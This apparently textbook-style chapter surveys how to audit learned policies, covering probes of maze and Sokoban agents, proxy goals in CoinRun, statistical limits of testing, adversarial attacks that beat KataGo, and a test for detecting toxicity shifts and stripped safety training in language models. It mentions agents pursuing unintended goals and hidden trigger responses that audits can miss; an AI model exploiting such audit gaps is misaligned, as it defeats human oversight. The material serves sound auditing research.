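In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these maze agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. During its training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares.

The team first recorded the agent's behaviour in 5,239 mazes where it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The team could predict this outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was near in a straight line, even after the team accounted for the number of steps to it. Only the number of steps should matter to an agent that maximises its reward. This agent's rule therefore depends on the layout of the maze, and neither "get the cheese" nor "go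 to the corner" describes it.

The team then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 channels, the activations were high near the cheese and moved with it.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should not affect the agent's choice when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the agent's most probable action at the point of choice changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in different places. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

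A second comparison gave weaker support. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and by 1.26% with it in a random place. For 11 randomly chosen other channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that they had expected a clearer result and may have picked channels that affect the agent's actions more in general. They also note that this average can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few decisive ones.

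The team could also redirect the agent by setting just one activation out of 32,768 to a high value, at the point in a cheese-tracking channel that corresponds to a chosen square. The agent often went to that square and ignored the real cheese, but this worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. The team measured success by the average probability (a geometric mean) that the agent takes each correct step towards the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. At 0.695 per step, the agent would take ten correct steps in a row only about 2.6% of the time, although it could still reach the target after a wrong turn.

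Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find. The experiments established that the edited channels are one cause of the agent's turns towards the cheese, but they did not produce a complete rule for when the agent prefers the cheese to the corner.

### From reading a plan to showing that the agent uses it

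In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A type of network called DRC, which repeats its calculations several times before each move, plays the game well and solves more levels when given extra time before its first move. These results suggest that it plans, but it has no built-in planner or model of the game, and it could instead have learned many rules of thumb that produce similar moves.

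Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set out to decide between these explanations. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions accordingly. They gathered their evidence in several steps:

1. They trained probes to read from the network, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Each of the simplest probes uses only the 32 activations at its square. Other probes read the agent's own future movements.
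2. They trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the activations. These did far worse, so the network had computed the information and the probes had not simply worked it out for themselves.
3. They watched the plan develop. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent wait for five steps, the plan became a better prediction of what the agent later did.
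4. They changed the plan. In levels with a short and a long route, they altered the activations so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the direction of the long route at its start. With changes to the last layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%.
5. They repeated this with random changes of similar size, which succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

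After the first three steps, it was still possible that the network computed the plan but didn't use it. The fourth step showed that changing the plan changes the agent's behaviour. The random changes were needed as a comparison because any large disturbance may push an agent off its usual route. The success rate of the random changes for the agent's own route varied widely between repetitions, so the 27.8% is only a rough figure. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples the team looked at, such as one where the agent abandoned a route because pushing a box along it would have blocked a corridor.

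Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another DRC network and could read its plan without a probe. In some channels, a high activation at a square means that a box there will later move in a particular direction, such as right. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the larger number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The experiment showed that the agent needs the plan to solve many levels.

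Taufeeque and colleagues also compared edits to these channels with edits based on probes, by trying to make the agent take a different action in 10,000 situations. For box movements, channel edits worked in 86.3% of cases and probe-based edits worked in 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The team attributes the difference to the probes also using channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe that predicts behaviour well can therefore be unreliable for identifying what causes it.

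Because the plan was easy to read, the team could partly work out how the network builds it. Some weights extend a route square by square. When the route hits a wall, negative activations spread back along it and erase it, making room for another. In one level, the team forced the activations near a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network picks whichever route connects a box to a target first. This is usually the shorter route, so the rule is hard to tell apart by behaviour from one that compares the lengths of routes and picks the shortest. An auditor might assume that the agent compares lengths, because each step in training slightly reduced the reward, but these channels don't represent length. Knowing this rule, the team could make the agent take the longer of two routes. They could not find a clear role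 for 21 of the channels, so the network may follow other rules that they missed.

### What past behaviour can prove about new situations

Any finite set of tests fits many rules. Suppose an auditor tests the Nim network on 400 of the 448 positions with a winning move, and it plays a winning move every time. It could still give any of 21 answers in each of the other 48 positions, so 21⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10⁶³, rules fit the results. Nearly all of these are absurd, and training is unlikely to produce them. But both CoinRun rules are simple, and testing the agent on a million more levels with the coin at the right end would not have shown which one it had learned.

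In one sense, a trained network has only one rule, the mapping that its parameters define. An auditor with a copy can run the network in any situation, but is still uncertain which short description of that mapping will hold in situations nobody has tried.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much an auditor can prove about an agent's future decisions from its past ones. They assume the agent acts as if guided by a world model, an internal model of what causes what, and always chooses the decision that is best according to this model. They also assume the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The auditor sees the decisions and their results but not the world model.

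In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In training, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of these patients and treatment A for half of them. The system then chooses for new patients who also take a second drug that gives them all healthy blood pressure. The auditor wants to know which treatment the system will choose.

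The training data show what happens to the 40% whose blood pressure was healthy anyway, but not how the other 60% would respond once the second drug has changed their blood pressure. The system's world model could contain any answer for those patients, so it might predict that treatment B works for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment A for between 20% and 80%. B's advantage over A therefore lies between −40 and 80 percentage points, and the auditor can't rule out either choice.

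An auditor can rule out a decision only if its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. Let p be the share of training patients who already had healthy blood pressure, and let a and b be the success rates of the two treatments among them. If the choice of treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the auditor can rule out A only if

p × b > p × a + (1 − p)

In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right is 0.8. For the condition to hold with the same success rates, p would have to be above two thirds. If p is one half or less, the condition cannot hold, however much better B is. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever their general version of this condition fails, there is a world model that fits all the observations and under which the agent would still prefer A.

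This limit is severe, but it applies only to what can be proved. In the original CoinRun training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so p was effectively zero and behaviour in training could prove nothing about levels with the coin elsewhere. A share of 2% is also much too small for a proof, yet it was enough to change what the agents did. The limit allows for every world model that fits the data, including very strange ones, while training favours some over others.

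Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible decisions. But Bellot and colleagues also show that if the agent learns only that something will change, but not how, the auditor can't rule out any decision.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support for assuming that an agent has a world model. It proves that agents able to handle a wide enough range of tasks must encode one in their policy. But the proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the model. The CoinRun agents learned only one task. The maze agent is drawn to cheese that is near in a straight line, which suggests that it doesn't always choose the best action. Without assuming that an agent has a world model and always chooses the best action, even more rules would fit the same behaviour, so an auditor could prove even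 less.

### Tests that separate rival rules

Auditors don't have to consider every possible rule, however. If they can name the plausible rivals, they can look for a situation in which those rules lead to different actions. Each such test eliminates at least one rival if every rule gives a definite action, so ten rivals require at most nine tests. Langosco and colleagues ran several tests of this kind:

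| Rewarded in training | Rival rules | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end of the level | Get the coin, or go to the end | Move the coin | Usually went to the end |
| Coin next to the end wall | Go to the wall, or keep moving right | Make the wall passable | Kept moving right in all 114 cases |
| Yellow line in a maze | Go to the line, or go to the yellow object | Offer a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases |
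| Opening chests with keys, when keys are scarce | Open chests, or collect keys | Provide more keys than chests | Usually collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

These tests need only black-box access to the agent and a game that the auditor can edit. Their weakness is that someone has to think of the competing rules first. A rule that passes the tests is only the best remaining candidate, and auditors are unlikely to think of a competing rule that differs from it only in a few rare situations.

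Knowing how the rule came about helps an auditor find a test that separates the possible rules. An auditor who saw the CoinRun training levels would notice that the coin was always in the same place and know to move it. With only the agent and more levels of the same kind, the auditor would probably have approved the agent. In Sokoban, the idea for such a test came from examining the network.

An auditor can sometimes easily identify a test that would distinguish between rival explanations but cannot ethically run it. Such a test of the asthma rule would require withholding the usual care from patients with asthma.

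## Go programs with a rare weakness and the limits of sampling

The CoinRun agents failed as soon as researchers moved the coin. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, had a weakness that was much harder to find. Professionals had used the program for about three years before researchers trained an opponent that beats it almost every time, although the same opponent loses to amateurs.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

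### A network trained to copy its own searches

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and estimates who will win. The search uses these numbers to decide which lines of play to examine, and KataGo then usually plays the move it examined most.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how the network learns from these searches. KataGo plays against itself and, on a quarter of its turns, runs a full search of up to 600 positions at first and 1,000 later. Only these turns become training examples for choosing moves. Each example records the share of the search's lines of play that began with each move, after subtracting lines that KataGo examined only for exploration. If 450 of the remaining 600 lines began with one move, 120 with another and 30 with a third, the network learns to give these moves probabilities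 of 75%, 20% and 5%. The examples don't include the lines of play themselves. Wu's main run produced about 241 million examples from 4.2 million games.

The network therefore condenses searches that KataGo then discards, and it is strong even by itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the best KataGo network of the time, playing without search, was about as strong as a top-100 European player. In matches KataGo normally searches as well, and researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

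### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues had grey-box access to KataGo's network. They trained a second network, the attacker, only to beat KataGo. The attacker started with random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

An attacker that starts as a random network almost always loses to a strong program, so it can hardly learn from the games. The team therefore trained it first against early versions of KataGo, which KataGo's developer had published, and switched to stronger ones as the attacker improved. Access to these early versions helped the team find the weakness.

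The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But a newly trained attacker won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when the program searched with 4,096 visits. Even with 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move, the unpatched program lost 36 of 50 games. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

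The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

People can use the same strategy. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several other Go programs.

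An auditor who had kept all the discarded searches would probably not have found the weakness in them. In Wu's run, each search covered at most about 1,000 positions, and KataGo lost to the attacker even when it searched 10,000 times as many. Knowing that KataGo learned by playing against itself is more useful. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the weakness, because an opponent that reasons in the same way may never try a strategy like the attacker's. An auditor who knew this would have had a reason to test KataGo against very different opponents, but would still have had to find one that could beat it.

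### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the practice games from positions in which an attack of this kind was under way. By May 2023, the network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original attacker, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network when it searched with 4,096 visits.

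Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and retraining the attacker. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer suspected that this led KataGo to misjudge large rings.

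| Defence | New attacker's method | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Ring, by an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
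| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each round of practice worked well against the attacks it covered. After nine rounds, the defended network beat all the earlier attackers but still lost often to the last one, which was trained with only 26% as much computing as the network. The different rings look much alike to a person and are equally easy for a person to defend against, but the network evidently did not learn the general idea.

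The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues think that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. The difficulty is producing the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as the defence over the nine rounds.

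### What a clean record proves

KataGo's record before 2022 and the patched program's 1,000 wins both looked excellent. A short calculation shows how much an auditor can conclude, at most, from such a record.

Suppose a rule fails on a share p of the inputs in some distribution, and an auditor draws n inputs from it independently. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual standard, the auditor rules out every p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value of p for which

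(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The 95% means that if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most about 5% of auditors who run 3,000 tests will see no failures.

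This calculation requires only black-box access and a way to recognise failures, so the auditor doesn't need to know how the rule works or where it came from. But a limit of one in a million on the failure rate requires 3 million clean tests. A system that makes a million decisions a day with a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 still fails almost 1,000 times a day.

The tests also have to be independent. If an auditor takes 100 positions from each of 30 games, positions from the same game may be so similar that the 3,000 tests provide only as much information as 30 independent ones. The limit is then about 10% instead of 0.1%.

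A short run of games without a loss proves very little. With 32 visits of search, the May 2023 network won all 50 of its games against the original attacker, which limits the attacker's true win rate to about 6%. The same network lost 5.9% of its games without search, so the 50 wins are barely enough to show that search helped.

### When an opponent chooses the inputs

The formula gives a failure rate below 0.3% for the patched KataGo, based on its 1,000 wins. The next attacker won every game. The calculation was correct, but it applied only to games against the old attacker. The new attacker was not a random draw from the same distribution, because Wang and colleagues had trained it to find games that KataGo loses.

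Suppose a Go program misjudges one in 10 million of the positions that arise in normal play. A test on 3,000 of these positions, chosen at random, has a 0.03% chance of including one that the program misjudges. An opponent who can steer the game to such a position wins every time. Testing 30 million random positions would probably reveal the fault, but sampling from normal play can't reveal a fault in positions that never arise there.

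The 3/n limit is an average-case claim about the failure rate over a stated distribution of inputs. A worst-case claim is that the rule doesn't fail on any input in a stated range, whoever chooses the input. The worst case matters more for a program that faces opponents, and average performance can be a poor guide to it.

A proof over all inputs, like those for the ACAS Xu networks, would establish a worst-case claim. But Wang and colleagues note that calculating exactly how much an opponent could exploit a policy is possible only in some small games, and Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

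An auditor can instead train attackers and report how much computing they needed to win. This is much more informative than playing ordinary games, but if the attackers fail, a better one may still exist. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games once the defended network used 4,096 visits, and more training did not help. An auditor who tried only this attacker might have concluded that the network is nearly safe when it searches enough. The last attacker in the series won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

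### One policy among a thousand

The attackers could learn from games they lost and from wins over weaker versions of KataGo. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) examines a case where an auditor gets no such hints.

In their example, each episode begins at the same point and continues at random into one of M branches. The policy can choose action 0 or action 1 in every state, and both always earn the same reward. There are M candidate policies, and candidate i chooses action 1 throughout branch i and action 0 in every other branch. The operator picks one candidate at random and deploys it. The auditor has the full list of candidates and has to identify the deployed one by choosing states and asking what the policy does there. Measuring performance doesn't help, because every candidate earns the maximum reward.

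Suppose M is 1,000 and the auditor can ask 100 questions. The best plan is to ask about 100 different branches. There is a 10% chance that one of them is the right branch, in which case the answer is action 1 and the auditor knows which policy it is. Otherwise, 900 candidates remain and nothing distinguishes them, so a guess is right with probability 1/900. The total probability of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/900 = 0.101, or 10.1%. For n questions and M candidates, the same reasoning gives

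n/M + (M − n)/M × 1/(M − n) = (n + 1)/M

For a 90% chance of success, n + 1 must be at least 900, so the auditor needs at least 899 questions, no matter how they are chosen. If each question could expose up to b candidates instead of one, the chance of success would be at most (nb + 1)/M.

The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of candidates. The word "exponentially" in the title can mislead because it describes growth with the number of binary digits needed to label the candidates. Ten digits are enough for 1,000 candidates, and each additional digit doubles both the number of possible candidates and the number of questions.

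This result agrees with the 3/n limit. One in 1,000 random episodes enters the unusual branch, so an auditor who watches 3,000 episodes has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Asking about each branch in turn is faster, but both methods become impractical when there are billions of branches.

Auditors often have an easier question than the one in this example. They may only want to know whether a policy ever chooses action 1, not where. Every candidate on the list does so somewhere, so an auditor who considers action 1 unacceptable could reject the policy without asking any questions. But if the list also includes a harmless policy that always chooses action 0, the auditor has to search for the unusual branch again. If the policy is one of the 1,000 others, 100 questions give the auditor a 10% chance of finding that branch.

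The task gets harder if the policy is partly random and the auditor sees only single actions instead of their probabilities. Shihab and colleagues consider a policy that chooses an action 50% of the time everywhere except in one unknown state, where the probability is slightly higher. If it is 58% and there are 1,024 possible states, detecting the difference takes on the order of 160,000 observations. The number of observations is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

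### When the search is short

Shihab and colleagues stress that having many equally good policies isn't enough to make auditing hard. Each question must also reveal very little, as in the example they constructed for this purpose.

They contrast it with an agent that takes one of the shortest paths from corner to corner of a square grid. An 8-by-8 grid has 3,432 such paths. Half begin by going right and half by going down, so the first answer eliminates half of the candidates. The auditor can ask for the agent's action at the start, move to the next square, ask again, and know the entire path after 14 questions.

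Auditing can also be easy if someone supplies a list of candidate behaviours and a short set of questions that distinguishes them. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions could separate 1,000 candidates. In the example with branches, no such short set exists. Shihab and colleagues don't claim that an auditor can produce a suitable list efficiently, and producing one may be the hardest part of auditing a large network.

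Developers can reduce the problem during training if they already have a policy they trust. They can subtract a penalty from the reward when the system departs from that policy, so that fewer alternatives remain nearly optimal. On a 6-by-6 grid with 252 shortest paths, a small penalty left 16 and a larger one left only the trusted path. Someone still has to audit the trusted policy first, and measuring how far a large system departs from it is difficult.

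The limit also assumes that the auditor can only ask questions and has no reason to suspect one branch more than another. Suppose training records rule out all but 20 of the 1,000 branches. The auditor then needs 17 questions for a 90% chance of success instead of 899. The records would make an audit practical even though they wouldn't identify the policy. White-box access could also help if the auditor can tell from the parameters which branches the policy treats differently.

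### Detecting a change in average behaviour

Sampling works much better when a behaviour is common enough to appear in a random sample. For example, a regulator that has approved a language model may want to know whether a later version is more toxic. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this that requires only black-box access to both versions and a program that scores their answers.

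The test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed:

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Both versions answer the same prompt, and the scoring program gives each answer a toxicity score between 0 and 1.
3. The auditor multiplies the stake by 1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score). The function φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to make the stake grow if the versions differ.
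4. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor reports a change. Otherwise, the auditor retrains φ and continues with the next prompt.

Suppose φ is 0.2 for a harmless answer and −0.2 for a toxic one. The stake is multiplied by 1.4 if only the new version's answer is toxic and by 0.6 if only the old version's is. It doesn't change if both answers are toxic or both are harmless. When the two versions behave alike, both kinds of disagreement are equally likely, and the average factor is 1. If the new version is toxic more often, the stake tends to grow. Nine prompts in a row on which only the new version is toxic would raise it from 1 to 20.7.

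If nothing has changed, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how long the test runs. The auditor can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop at any time while keeping the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%. In an ordinary statistical test, each additional look at the data raises the chance of a false alarm.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three language models, producing ten altered versions of each. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of attempts, using up to 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

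The auditor can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores small differences. Richter and colleagues used this to check five versions of Llama 3 that had been trained further on tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and mathematics. With a low tolerance, the test detected a change in all five every time. One had become more toxic than a version that someone else had deliberately trained to refuse less. An auditor could have discovered this without knowing about the additional training.

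The 5% guarantee covers only false alarms. If the test raises no alarm, the new version may still have changed in ways that the prompts or the scoring program miss. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the test to find isolated changes, such as a hidden response to a particular trigger. If the new version behaves differently on only one prompt in a million, 4,000 random prompts have a 0.4% chance of including such a prompt, and a single one would barely change the stake.

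## Small transformers whose rule has been read in full

Sampling can miss a rare exception, but an auditor who could read the whole rule from the parameters wouldn't have to sample. Researchers have come closest to this with small transformers that do arithmetic. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. It turns each input item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses attention heads to pass information between items.

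In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 113, that is, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after division by 113. The network has four attention heads followed by a layer of 512 ReLU units, with about 227,000 parameters in total. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly learned those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

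### Addition on a circle

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. For addition modulo 7, each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, or two steps. So the answer is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

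The network doesn't output an angle. It gives every candidate answer c a score, and the highest score wins. With base p, the score is a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many steps' worth of angle separate neighbouring numbers. These are the scores for 5 + 4 in base 7:

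| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency widens the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. This matters more in base 113, where a single circle with k = 1 would give the correct answer's two neighbours a score of 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

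To add angles, the network has to combine the two numbers. The embedding of each number contains the cosine and sine of its angle at each frequency. The attention heads and ReLU units then approximate two standard identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The last step compares the results with the cosine and sine of each candidate answer.

### Tests of the reading

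Nanda and colleagues first found the pattern in the parameters. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeable in the embeddings, and five of those mattered later in the network. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When the team replaced the network's scores with this sum, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

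For 433 of the 512 ReLU units, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the unit's activation. Replacing all 433 activations with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

The team then removed parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores sharply increased the loss, while removing everything else from the scores reduced it by 70%. The final step takes ten quantities from the ReLU units, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Without them, the network did worse than if it had given every answer equal probability. These experiments show that the network uses these parts of the calculation and needs almost nothing else, whereas the Sokoban experiments showed only that an agent uses its plan.

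Nanda and colleagues read the rule from the finished weights, without replaying the training. They needed the rule to study the training, which they did by measuring how well earlier versions of the network performed with only the five frequencies. The circular mechanism formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 rounds, while accuracy on new pairs was still low. That accuracy rose suddenly afterwards, as the network lost the answers it had memorised. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how such features arise from random starting values in a simpler network without attention.

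### Another procedure with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. They use the name "clock" for the procedure described above. When they fixed the attention so that it weighted both numbers equally, the network still reached perfect accuracy, but it used a different procedure, which they call the "pizza".

The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. Modulo 7, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies in the direction of 231.4 degrees. The numbers 0 and 2 have the same sum, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 51.4 degrees. Doubling the angles gives 462.9 and 102.9 degrees, which are both the direction of the number 2. The network can approximately double an angle using absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, whereas the clock procedure has to multiply.

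When the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, and all the scores shrink by the factor |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. In base 7 with k = 1, the correct answer scores 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, although both sums equal 2. In base 59, the factor can fall to 0.03. Different frequencies put different pairs opposite each other, so a network can use one circle to make up for low scores on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, whereas a clock network with three circles got every answer right.

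The two procedures give the same answers, so an auditor who sees only the answers can't tell them apart. With grey-box access, the auditor can check whether the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues measure this by dividing the score's average variation among pairs at the same distance by its variation among all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. White-box access allows a second test, which compares how a score responds to small changes in each number's embedding. The pizza network adds the embeddings first, so the two responses are nearly identical (99.4% similarity). In the clock network, the effect of changing one number depends on the other, and the similarity was 33.4%.

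Many networks used neither procedure. Embeddings formed circles in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and in 6 to 12% of the networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these for later. An auditor who reads one network therefore learns little about another, even if both solve the same task perfectly.

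Later work disputes that the clock and the pizza are different procedures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract procedure covers both. For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined two of Zhong's published networks, one of each kind, and trained hundreds more. In both published networks, the inputs to the ReLU units that share a frequency form a flat disc, the shape that adding two points on a circle produces. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur in practice.

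Their evidence about the inputs to the ReLU units is convincing. But the two published networks can share this geometry and still differ in how much their final scores depend on distance, which is what Zhong and colleagues measured. Whether that makes them two rules or two versions of one depends on how much detail a description of a rule should include. Specialists still disagree about this, even though anyone can download the networks and run them on every input.

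### Turning a mechanism into a proof

A reading of a network can sound right and still leave out something important. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test a reading by using it to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number. They judge the proof by its length, measured in arithmetic operations, and by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. If the reading is good, the proof can be short and still guarantee a high accuracy.

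Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has one attention head and no ReLU units. The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 12, 40, 41, 7, about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so the network answers 41. The input 40, 40, 41, 40 is harder because the three 40s together get almost as much attention as the 41.

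Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's parameters and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number can't exceed the true accuracy. Where the reading doesn't explain part of the network, the program assumes that part lowers accuracy as much as possible.

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof, called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. This is enough because attention averages what it copies. For example, if the network is right on every input made up of 41, 7 and 12 that ends in 7 and has 41 as its largest number, and on the corresponding inputs made up of 41, 7 and 40, then it is also right on 12, 40, 41, 7. Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism, such as the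 fact that the attention a number gets hardly depends on the last number in the input.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on the 151 networks. The table gives averages for five of them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
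| Sub-cubic, with a crude error limit for one component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than checking every input and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the work by another factor of 16 lowers the result by 25 more points.

Most of the loss in the guarantee comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together, which also happens when a verifier tracks only the range of each unit's output. These errors build up from step to step. A single pattern, about 600 times as strong as the next, almost perfectly describes the central table that sets how much attention each number gets. But simplifying each of the matrices behind that table separately, and assuming the worst about how the errors combine, made the guarantee useless.

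A weak guarantee therefore doesn't prove that the reading is wrong, but proofs of the same type tended to give better guarantees for networks that the reading described more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading any explanation of a network's mechanism on both accuracy and simplicity.

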